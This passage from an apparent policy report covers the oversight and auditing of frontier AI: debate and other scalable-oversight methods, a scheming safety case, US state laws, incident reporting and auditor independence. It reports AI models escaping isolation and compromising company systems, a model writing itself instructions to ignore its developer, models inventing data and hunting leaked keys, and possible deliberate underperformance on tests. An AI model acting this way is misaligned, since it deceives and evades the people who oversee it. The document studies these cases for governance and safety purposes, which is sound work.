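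The most independent choice is a model with open weights, which the agency can store, run on its own machines and keep unchanged indefinitely, but it may be less capable than the newest models it has to evaluate. The agency could use it alongside a commercial evaluator so that no company's products are evaluated only by that company's own model. The agency should also keep a set of labelled transcripts so that it can test a replacement evaluator quickly.

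### How a weaker model can judge a stronger one

A judge weaker than the model it evaluates may miss subtle misconduct or fail to recognise a right answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave too little credit to models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

Human checks can correct an AI evaluator's errors, but they take people's time. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An AI evaluator can reduce it further on easy judgements, such as spotting refusals. On the hardest questions about a new frontier model, people would still have to do at least half of the labelling.

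Researchers have tried to help the judge by giving it an assistant as capable as the target. In the simplest method, called critique, the target gives an answer with its reasons, another model points to specific flaws, and the judge checks only those points. This can work because checking whether line 40 of a program contains an error is often much easier than finding the error.

Debate adds replies. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. A typical debate might run as follows:

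1. Two capable models defend opposite answers to the same question.
2. One of them breaks its argument into steps.
3. The other names the step it disputes.
4. The first model breaks that step into smaller ones, and they continue until the dispute concerns a point simple enough for the judge to check.
5. The judge checks that point, which decides the debate.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one is false. If the opponent can always identify which half contains the error, ten rounds of halving will isolate it, and the judge has to check only that step. Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of debate, a judge with little time can settle problems that would take vastly longer to solve in full.

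In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that debate assumes one of the two models argues for the truth. An agency may need the method precisely because it doesn't know whether it can trust either. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so tangled that the honest one can't find the false step, even though it knows the conclusion is false. This is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites recent mathematical work on when debate remains reliable despite such arguments.

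### What happens as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the gap between the overseer and its opponent. They had language models play four games and rated them with Elo, the rating system used in chess. In each game:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

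Each model had a general rating from a public leaderboard and separate ratings as overseer and opponent in each game. The separate ratings matter because greater general ability may help one side more than the other.

They then calculated the best chance of success when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. The calculation allows for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check must succeed, so a chain of three checks that each succeed 80% of the time works only 51% of the time.

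| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge can be right half the time by guessing between two answers. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on the main set of questions, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, stronger judges did little better.

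In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models, and many would have been obvious to a person.

An agency can't use these percentages as error rates for its own evaluator because they come from simple games between models that are now old. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge. The general pattern does agree with a 2024 study, cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which weak models could judge strong ones in some settings, but not when the gap between them became too large.

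Guan and colleagues' 2026 method removes the need for an honest debater. The judge questions one model, returns it to a saved earlier state and asks a different question, so the model can't adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones. The method works only for conclusions that would survive a few errors in the underlying facts. A false conclusion of this kind needs many false facts to support it, so random checks will probably find one. If at least 10% of the facts had to be false, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching one.

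In the experiment, which used a toy problem based on recognising handwritten digits, the judge made about 76 checks, while the full computation needed up to 67 million. The judge must also control the machine that the model runs on, and the model must have nowhere else to store notes. An agency that reaches a model through the developer's servers doesn't have that control.

Bodkin and colleagues report no documented use of debate in production, and none of the developers' documents discussed here contradicts them. Simpler forms of AI oversight are in use, in which one model monitors another without a debate. OpenAI tried GPT-4o as a monitor on a real training run of a more capable model, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon lists monitoring among its safeguards.

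### Could debate help an agency review a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Google DeepMind made one for its Gemini models that covers scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. The paper argues that scheming requires a model to understand its own situation and get around oversight, and that the Gemini models are very unlikely to scheme successfully because they did poorly on tests of both abilities.

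If an agency had one model defend this case and another attack it, the attacker might raise at least three objections:

- The models scored poorly because the testers gave them inadequate tools. Staff can check this by rerunning a test with better tools, so debate would have turned a long document into one manageable question.
- Scheming may require less ability than the tests assume. No record can settle this, and a judge might simply side with the more persuasive model.
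- The models may have failed on purpose. A model that could do this unnoticed would already have some of the ability that the tests are meant to rule out. Staff could look at how it performs after brief training, but the test scores alone can't answer the objection.

Guan and colleagues' random checks wouldn't help much here, because a single false premise can invalidate a safety case. Debaters can also share a blind spot. If both overlook the same flaw, neither raises it, and the safety case appears sound to the judge.

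An agency could reasonably use AI critics to look for weaknesses in a safety case and have staff check each objection against the evidence. It shouldn't treat a win for the defender as proof that the case is sound. To test the critics, it could plant known flaws in old safety cases, as it would plant violations among transcripts. The estimate would be less precise because there are far fewer safety cases than transcripts. If the critics found 24 of 30 planted flaws, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

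## What developers do: automated testing and reporting

Developers supply most of the safety cases, test scores and transcripts that an agency's AI evaluator reads. Before anyone else can check a model, its developer has to run meaningful tests, keep the records, publish a safety framework and report incidents, ideally in a form that software can read. Three US states have passed laws requiring some of these steps. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

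### What the three state laws require

The three laws have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

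A large developer in California must publish a safety framework that describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and their results.

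SB 53 leaves each developer to choose its own tests and thresholds, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. This lets the tests change as models do, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, which are hard to break. New York's version, in the text published by the New York State Assembly (2026), requires the framework to describe these matters "in detail", which may help a little.

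Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start dates for Illinois, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the state's reporting deadlines. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
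| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Regularly |
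| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's deadline is also stricter than California's because the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. The fines are small everywhere. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

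The California and New York laws contain few rules on keeping records. A developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets or security, and must then keep the full version for five years. Neither law requires it to keep the test transcripts. A developer could delete them after writing its summary, leaving an agency's AI evaluator with only the summary to read.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. An employee may know about a test that the company left out of its report, which an AI evaluator can't discover from the report alone. The final RAISE Act has no such protection for employees, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

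### What counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
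3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The first three definitions all require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft alone would not be reportable under the first definition. New York uses the same four definitions.

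The Hugging Face breach, the most serious known incident of its kind, is at best a borderline case under this wording. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of two companies' systems. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the breach would probably have to fall under the fourth definition. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking rather than escape. But a lawyer could still dispute whether the agents' methods were "deceptive" and whether they showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

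The public can't easily find out how a developer resolved such a question, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosures cover much more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a batch from September. In one case, an unreleased model had written instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing similar text. In others, models searched for leaked access keys, invented data or uploaded files to public websites. An agency would want to know about all six, even though none is obviously a critical safety incident, because near misses show which controls are failing before anyone gets hurt.

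OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases take longer, and the company decides which group a case belongs to. The earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, 11 months before the public heard of it.

Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, would drop the definition's requirement for actual harm but also leave out models that deceive their developers. An agency that wants early warnings would need a definition that covers such deception and doesn't require actual harm.

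### Reports that software can read

Neither California's law nor New York's requires machine-readable reports. A developer can publish the required information on a new model in a system card, a public document about the model's abilities, risks and tests. California's incident form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether the event involved internal use.

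New York has broader powers. Its new office can prescribe the form of the disclosure statement that large developers must file, though the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details. The office can also make rules requiring developers to report more, including by providing information after an incident and submitting their safety frameworks. It could probably use this rulemaking power to require structured files without a new law.

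For each test, such a file might give the exact model version, the test version, the number of attempts, the tools available and the score. It could also link to the transcripts in a standard format, such as the one UK AISI and CAISI already use. A simple program could check whether a developer had dropped a test since its last model, or whether a summary didn't match the scores. A language model can also extract numbers from an ordinary document, but it may misread them, and it can't recover a number the developer left out.

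### Which compliance work AI can take over

All this reporting costs money, and opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would slow companies down. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI will make much of the work cheaper, although they place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate over how strictly to regulate AI.

They expect AI agents to take over many tasks that people do at a computer. The technical tasks include attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running safety benchmarks, helping to explain how the model reaches its decisions, and doing much of the work of securing its weights. On the legal side, agents could track changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, write required reports, train staff and answer a regulator's questions.

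Some work would remain:

- Physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre, are beyond software agents.
- Some tests need people by design, such as those in which experts try to provoke a model in ways nobody has thought of.
- Waiting periods take as long as the law says. If a developer had to wait six months before releasing a model's weights, AI could not shorten the wait.

The law professor Paul Ohm has argued that compliance costs will fall almost to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain, and they point out that a future fall in costs doesn't settle what lawmakers should do now.

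If their argument holds for SB 53, an AI agent could draft nearly all of a developer's report on a new model and search the developer's logs for possible incidents. But deciding whether an incident shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk is a legal judgement with consequences for the company, and someone should be answerable for it.

### A law that waits for the technology

A legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only once AI makes compliance cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier call this an automatability trigger. No state has adopted one. They offer their wording as an illustration, and any of its numbers could change.

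Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that could help a person without advanced training in synthetic biology make a pathogen. To count as help, the model would have to raise that person's chance of success by 50%, or cut the cost by 50%, compared with having only the internet.

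The sample law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines, using reasonable discretion, that a suitable automated tool exists. It sets no deadline for seeking such a tool, so a Secretary who disliked the law could keep it from taking effect for years by not making that determination.

**Clause (a) is that the tool can determine whether the law covers a model.** This is difficult because the legal test concerns what a person could achieve in a laboratory, so the tool would have to predict the result of a human study from the model's answers. The wording also needs to be clarified, because if a novice has a 2% chance of success, an increase "by 50%" could mean a rise to 3% or to 52%. A study would need roughly 3,800 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 3%, but only about ten to detect a rise to 52%.

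**Clause (b) allows at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives.** To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would need to see it identify about 300 of them without a miss. Researchers have confirmed far fewer than 300 models that help people make pathogens. They could train some on purpose, as they did for AuditBench, but creating hundreds of these models would undermine the goal of preventing such help.

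**Clause (c)** requires the evaluation to be available to every covered firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model. That is 0.1% of the $10 million computing threshold, so even a start-up could afford it. It is also one fortieth of the computing bill for the Hugging Face investigation, although that work involved reconstructing an attack rather than classifying a model. The cap covers the price of the evaluation but not the firm's staff time.

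**Clause (d)** concerns an easily interpretable summary for human review. Like the passages an AI evaluator cites, the summary would help a person overturn a mistaken finding, but it would not help them notice a dangerous model that the tool had passed.

### How the trigger could fail

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous ability may arrive before the tool. For example, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No tool is publicly known to identify such models with error rates as low as 1%. A law on hacking models with this trigger would probably not yet have taken effect when Astra arrived.

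Lawmakers could reduce this danger by setting a date on which the law takes effect even if nobody has built the tool. Some firms might then face the high compliance costs that the trigger was meant to prevent, but a legislature that worries more about a pathogen than about those costs should accept them.

O’Keefe and Frazier also argue that a trigger would encourage companies to build the tool by promising them a market. This seems right for independent testing companies, though they would have few customers until the Secretary acted. But frontier developers, who have the most relevant expertise, would bring a law into force against themselves by building the tool. Public funding may therefore matter more than the trigger, and O’Keefe and Frazier suggest several kinds, including subsidised computing and advance promises to buy a working tool.

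A firm could also give the tool misleading data, for instance by submitting a weaker version of its model or training the model until the tool passed it. An error rate measured on honest submissions is weak evidence of how the tool would handle such cases, so the tool would need the same private tests and checks on the model's identity as an agency's own evaluator.

Even with honest data, most of the tool's flags would be false if dangerous models were rare. If five models in 1,000 were dangerous, for example, about ten out of 15 flags would be false. Each firm with a flagged model would then need a human study to show that the flag was wrong, which is the kind of cost the trigger was meant to spare small firms.

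### Safe harbours for approved tools

Once an official has approved a tool, the law could reward firms for using it. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several versions of this safe harbour. A firm might get fewer or less intrusive inspections. A court might assume that the firm had complied unless the agency proved otherwise, which is called a rebuttable presumption. In the strongest version, proper use of the tool would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care, and nobody could sue the firm for negligence.

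They would deny this protection to firms that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information. They also want the tools to resist manipulation, and they suggest that regulators wait until several suppliers offer such tools, so that competition limits prices.

The presumption seems the most workable, because an agency could still present evidence that the tool was wrong. Fewer inspections would be riskier, since inspections are one of the main ways to discover that a firm has misled the tool. An agency could make routine visits rarer but keep some random ones. The protection against negligence suits goes too far for a tool with known errors. If the tool passed a dangerous model, the people harmed would have no negligence claim against the firm, however strong their other evidence.

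California and New York already have a narrower arrangement for incident reports. Their agencies may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that declares it will follow that standard counts as complying with the state rule.

### What OpenAI does internally

Developers already automate much of their own testing, regardless of what the law requires. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's internal system in some detail.

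OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's document.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. Letting staff use a model in their ordinary work is a big step, because the model gains access to the internet and to the company's source code and internal messages. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays records of real programming sessions to see how it behaves. Before public release, an automated system attacks the model again, and outside groups test the most capable models.

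AI does much of the monitoring too. In September, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give that order.

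The reviews remain internal. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one assessing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and the other assessing the safeguards. An internal advisory group reads both and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company accepts that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

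An outsider can verify only part of this:

| What OpenAI says | What the public can see | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Models pass a safety review before each stage | The system card at release | The review documents, including those for models that OpenAI held back |
| OpenAI monitors all frontier model activity in research and internal use | Incidents that OpenAI discloses | A comparison of the monitoring logs with server records, and planted violations |
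| A halt order stops output within 35 seconds | OpenAI's statement | An unannounced drill, timed by an outsider |
| Outside groups test the most capable models | Any results that OpenAI or the groups publish | The agreements on what the groups could examine and publish |

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the 35-second control didn't work and OpenAI knew it, California's attorney general might have a case. It would be harder to fine the company for dropping the control. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the EU, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. California can fine OpenAI for failing to follow the framework that SB 53 requires,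 but not for just abandoning a voluntary practice outside it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. They could carry out some of the checks in the table if OpenAI agrees. None of the three state laws gives an outside assessor the right to insist on these checks until the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

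## What outside auditors do: licensing, independence and payment

Under the Illinois law, outside auditors rather than state officials will check developers from 2028. Several federal proposals would also have private organisations do much of the checking, supervised by an agency. Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for private auditing. Companies that assess themselves have a mixed record in other industries, and publishing more information has limited value because many details have to stay secret and take expertise to interpret. Governments could examine the secret material themselves, but they may not have enough skilled staff to do all of it, or may be too slow to change their methods.

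Private auditors would only partly solve the agencies' staffing problem, because they would recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Since they can pay more than a government, they may attract people from the developers, but they may also leave an agency with too few staff to tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Voluntary audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of rigour, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's result. At level one, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly vouch for one system. At level two, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. Only at level four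 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

In the Heron example, a level-one audit might confirm that the model's safeguards work as Northgate described. It could easily miss a more dangerous version that Northgate used internally and never mentioned.

A company has little reason to volunteer for a demanding audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy and rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from coverage.

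### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

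The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies accepted in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

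The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who signs a contract in December may not know what standards the controls are supposed to meet.

Desai (2026), the head of an assessment firm, criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO* for not specifying who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

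Desai's article discloses that Schellman, the firm she runs, sells accredited AI assurance. Rules like these would probably bring it business. The gap is still real, because none of the five dated commitments sets a qualification for auditors or names a body to accredit them.

None of them requires a company to show the auditor's report to the government or the public either. A company that misses a date breaks a public promise but faces no penalty under the commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

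### Licensed verifiers

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more formal system called regulatory markets. A government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each company would have to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome.

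This works best when the government can measure the outcome. In some industries, accidents are common enough to show which regulators are doing well, but AI catastrophes are so rare that a careless regulator could go years without one.

Recent bills in Congress adapt the idea by having the government license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether developers meet safety requirements. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first draft of the act on 4 June. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, this draft would have required IVO audits twice a year and shielded the IVOs from liability.

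In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier AI into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still in committee in September and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. The bill contains two outside checks, both more specific than the accord's.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
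|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Six signatories | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Do the safety controls work? | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | Nobody | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
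| How often | Not set | Every year | At least every six months |

The IVO assessment matters because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and pass the compliance audit. But the bill's test for whether safeguards are good enough is hard to apply, because they must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An AI evaluator can measure how often Heron helps with an attack, but not how much Heron will benefit medicine. Two honest IVOs could read the same transcripts and disagree, and a developer could justify an enormous risk by predicting enormous benefits.

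To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, technologies and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this approach because the approach draws on specialists' expertise and keeps detailed technical standards out of the law. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that outside audits under OpenAI's proposed federal framework would rely on methods that don't yet exist, a problem that applies here too. The FRONTIER Act calls for applicants to develop the methods, but an official must still decide whether those methods are adequate. That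 decision takes much of the expertise that the private auditors were supposed to provide. Expert panels could advise the official, though they would need people from the same small pool of specialists.

### What follows a bad finding

If an IVO finds a serious weakness, the FRONTIER Act sets out these steps:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, with the corrections it recommends.
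2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do.
3. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Between scheduled reports, the IVO must send a new report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, or that something the developer told the Under Secretary has become untrue. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model.

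Short of such an emergency, the steps have a gap, because the bill sets no fine for a developer that answers an IVO's report on time but rejects the corrections. A developer that doesn't hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary could close the gap through the regulations that the bill calls for on when corrective action is mandatory.

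An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a good reason to put their concerns in writing. It may also lead them to list every conceivable problem, leaving the agency to work out which ones matter.

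People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms would risk verifying a frontier model without some protection from lawsuits. But with this much protection, an IVO's main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing its licence, so the agency would have to check the IVO's work.

### The revised bill and the European approach

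The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to this limit on states and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

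Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the IVOs, sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. It also lacks Obernolte's formal support, so it is no longer bipartisan. The rival MONITOR Act would also rely on IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

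The European Union sets qualifications for outside evaluators but doesn't license them. The AI Office oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice, which generally expects developers of the riskiest models to use independent outside evaluators. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience testing models and adequate information security. A developer may go without an outside evaluator if it can't find anyone qualified after a proper search.

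Developers are the first to judge who is qualified. If the AI Office wants them all to apply the same standard, it will have to review their choices or publish more detailed criteria.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even a report every six months can be out of date when the leading companies together release new models more than once a quarter. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access, and might notice a failed test or a weakened safeguard soon after it happens. OpenAI has agreements for this kind of evaluation with four outside groups.

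The Hugging Face investigation shows why it helps auditors to be on site. The investigators obtained most of their transcripts only after they noticed gaps in the first set, and an auditor who received a finished file might not have known that anything was missing.

An embedded evaluator's weakness is its need for the company's continued goodwill. Where access is voluntary, the developer can narrow or end it, so an organisation that publishes a harsh report may lose access it needs for other research. The Hugging Face investigators admitted to a similar worry when they wrote their report. An agency could reduce this pressure by requiring developers to report when an evaluator's access ends, and why. Evaluators could also rotate between companies so they don't grow too close to the people they assess.

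### Who pays, who chooses and who can dismiss

The developer chooses the auditor, and usually pays it, in all these arrangements except the SAFE AI Act's. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from making a compliance auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, or from using an auditor with which it has financial ties. The bill leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary.

An auditor paid a fixed fee still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants the next contract. If eight developers shared four IVOs equally, each IVO would have two clients and could lose half its income by upsetting one. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for creating a competitive market, but if developers choose their IVOs, the IVOs may compete to be easy to deal with.

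The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

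The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a safety framework. Even so, an agency could copy the main features by collecting fees from developers, assigning auditors from an approved list and repeating some of their tests. At first, there may be too few qualified auditors to make assignment meaningful.

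Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for favourable terms. They also want people to wait before moving between jobs at AI companies and jobs at auditors.

Dismissal needs its own rule, and the FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs doesn't contain one. A developer that received a critical report could replace the IVO with a more lenient one, as long as the new one was licensed. Under American securities law, a public company that dismisses its financial auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements between them. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI agency could require the same, or require developers to get its approval before changing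 IVOs.

Auditors also need to be inspected. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government having the final say over its standards. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit, a conflict of interest much like the one in Desai's example of a firm that assesses controls it helped design.

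### What gets published

Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish. But Desai argues that evaluators must be free to report unfavourable findings, and that readers need to know what an assessment left out. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and the public might receive a summary or redacted version.

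The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. An IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access, so readers could tell whether it found no problems because it wasn't allowed to look. The developer would redact the public copy and justify what it removed. Federal or state officials who thought it had removed too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

The developer would also publish the summary, which is the only part many people will read. The developer could describe a serious weakness there as an area for improvement. Having the IVO write the summary would prevent this without revealing more secrets.

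The Under Secretary would get the full IVO report directly. The bill is less clear about compliance audits, because one clause has developers send the Under Secretary a redacted report and another requires an unredacted copy. The difference matters if an agency wants its own AI evaluator to check the auditor's work.

### When auditors use AI evaluators

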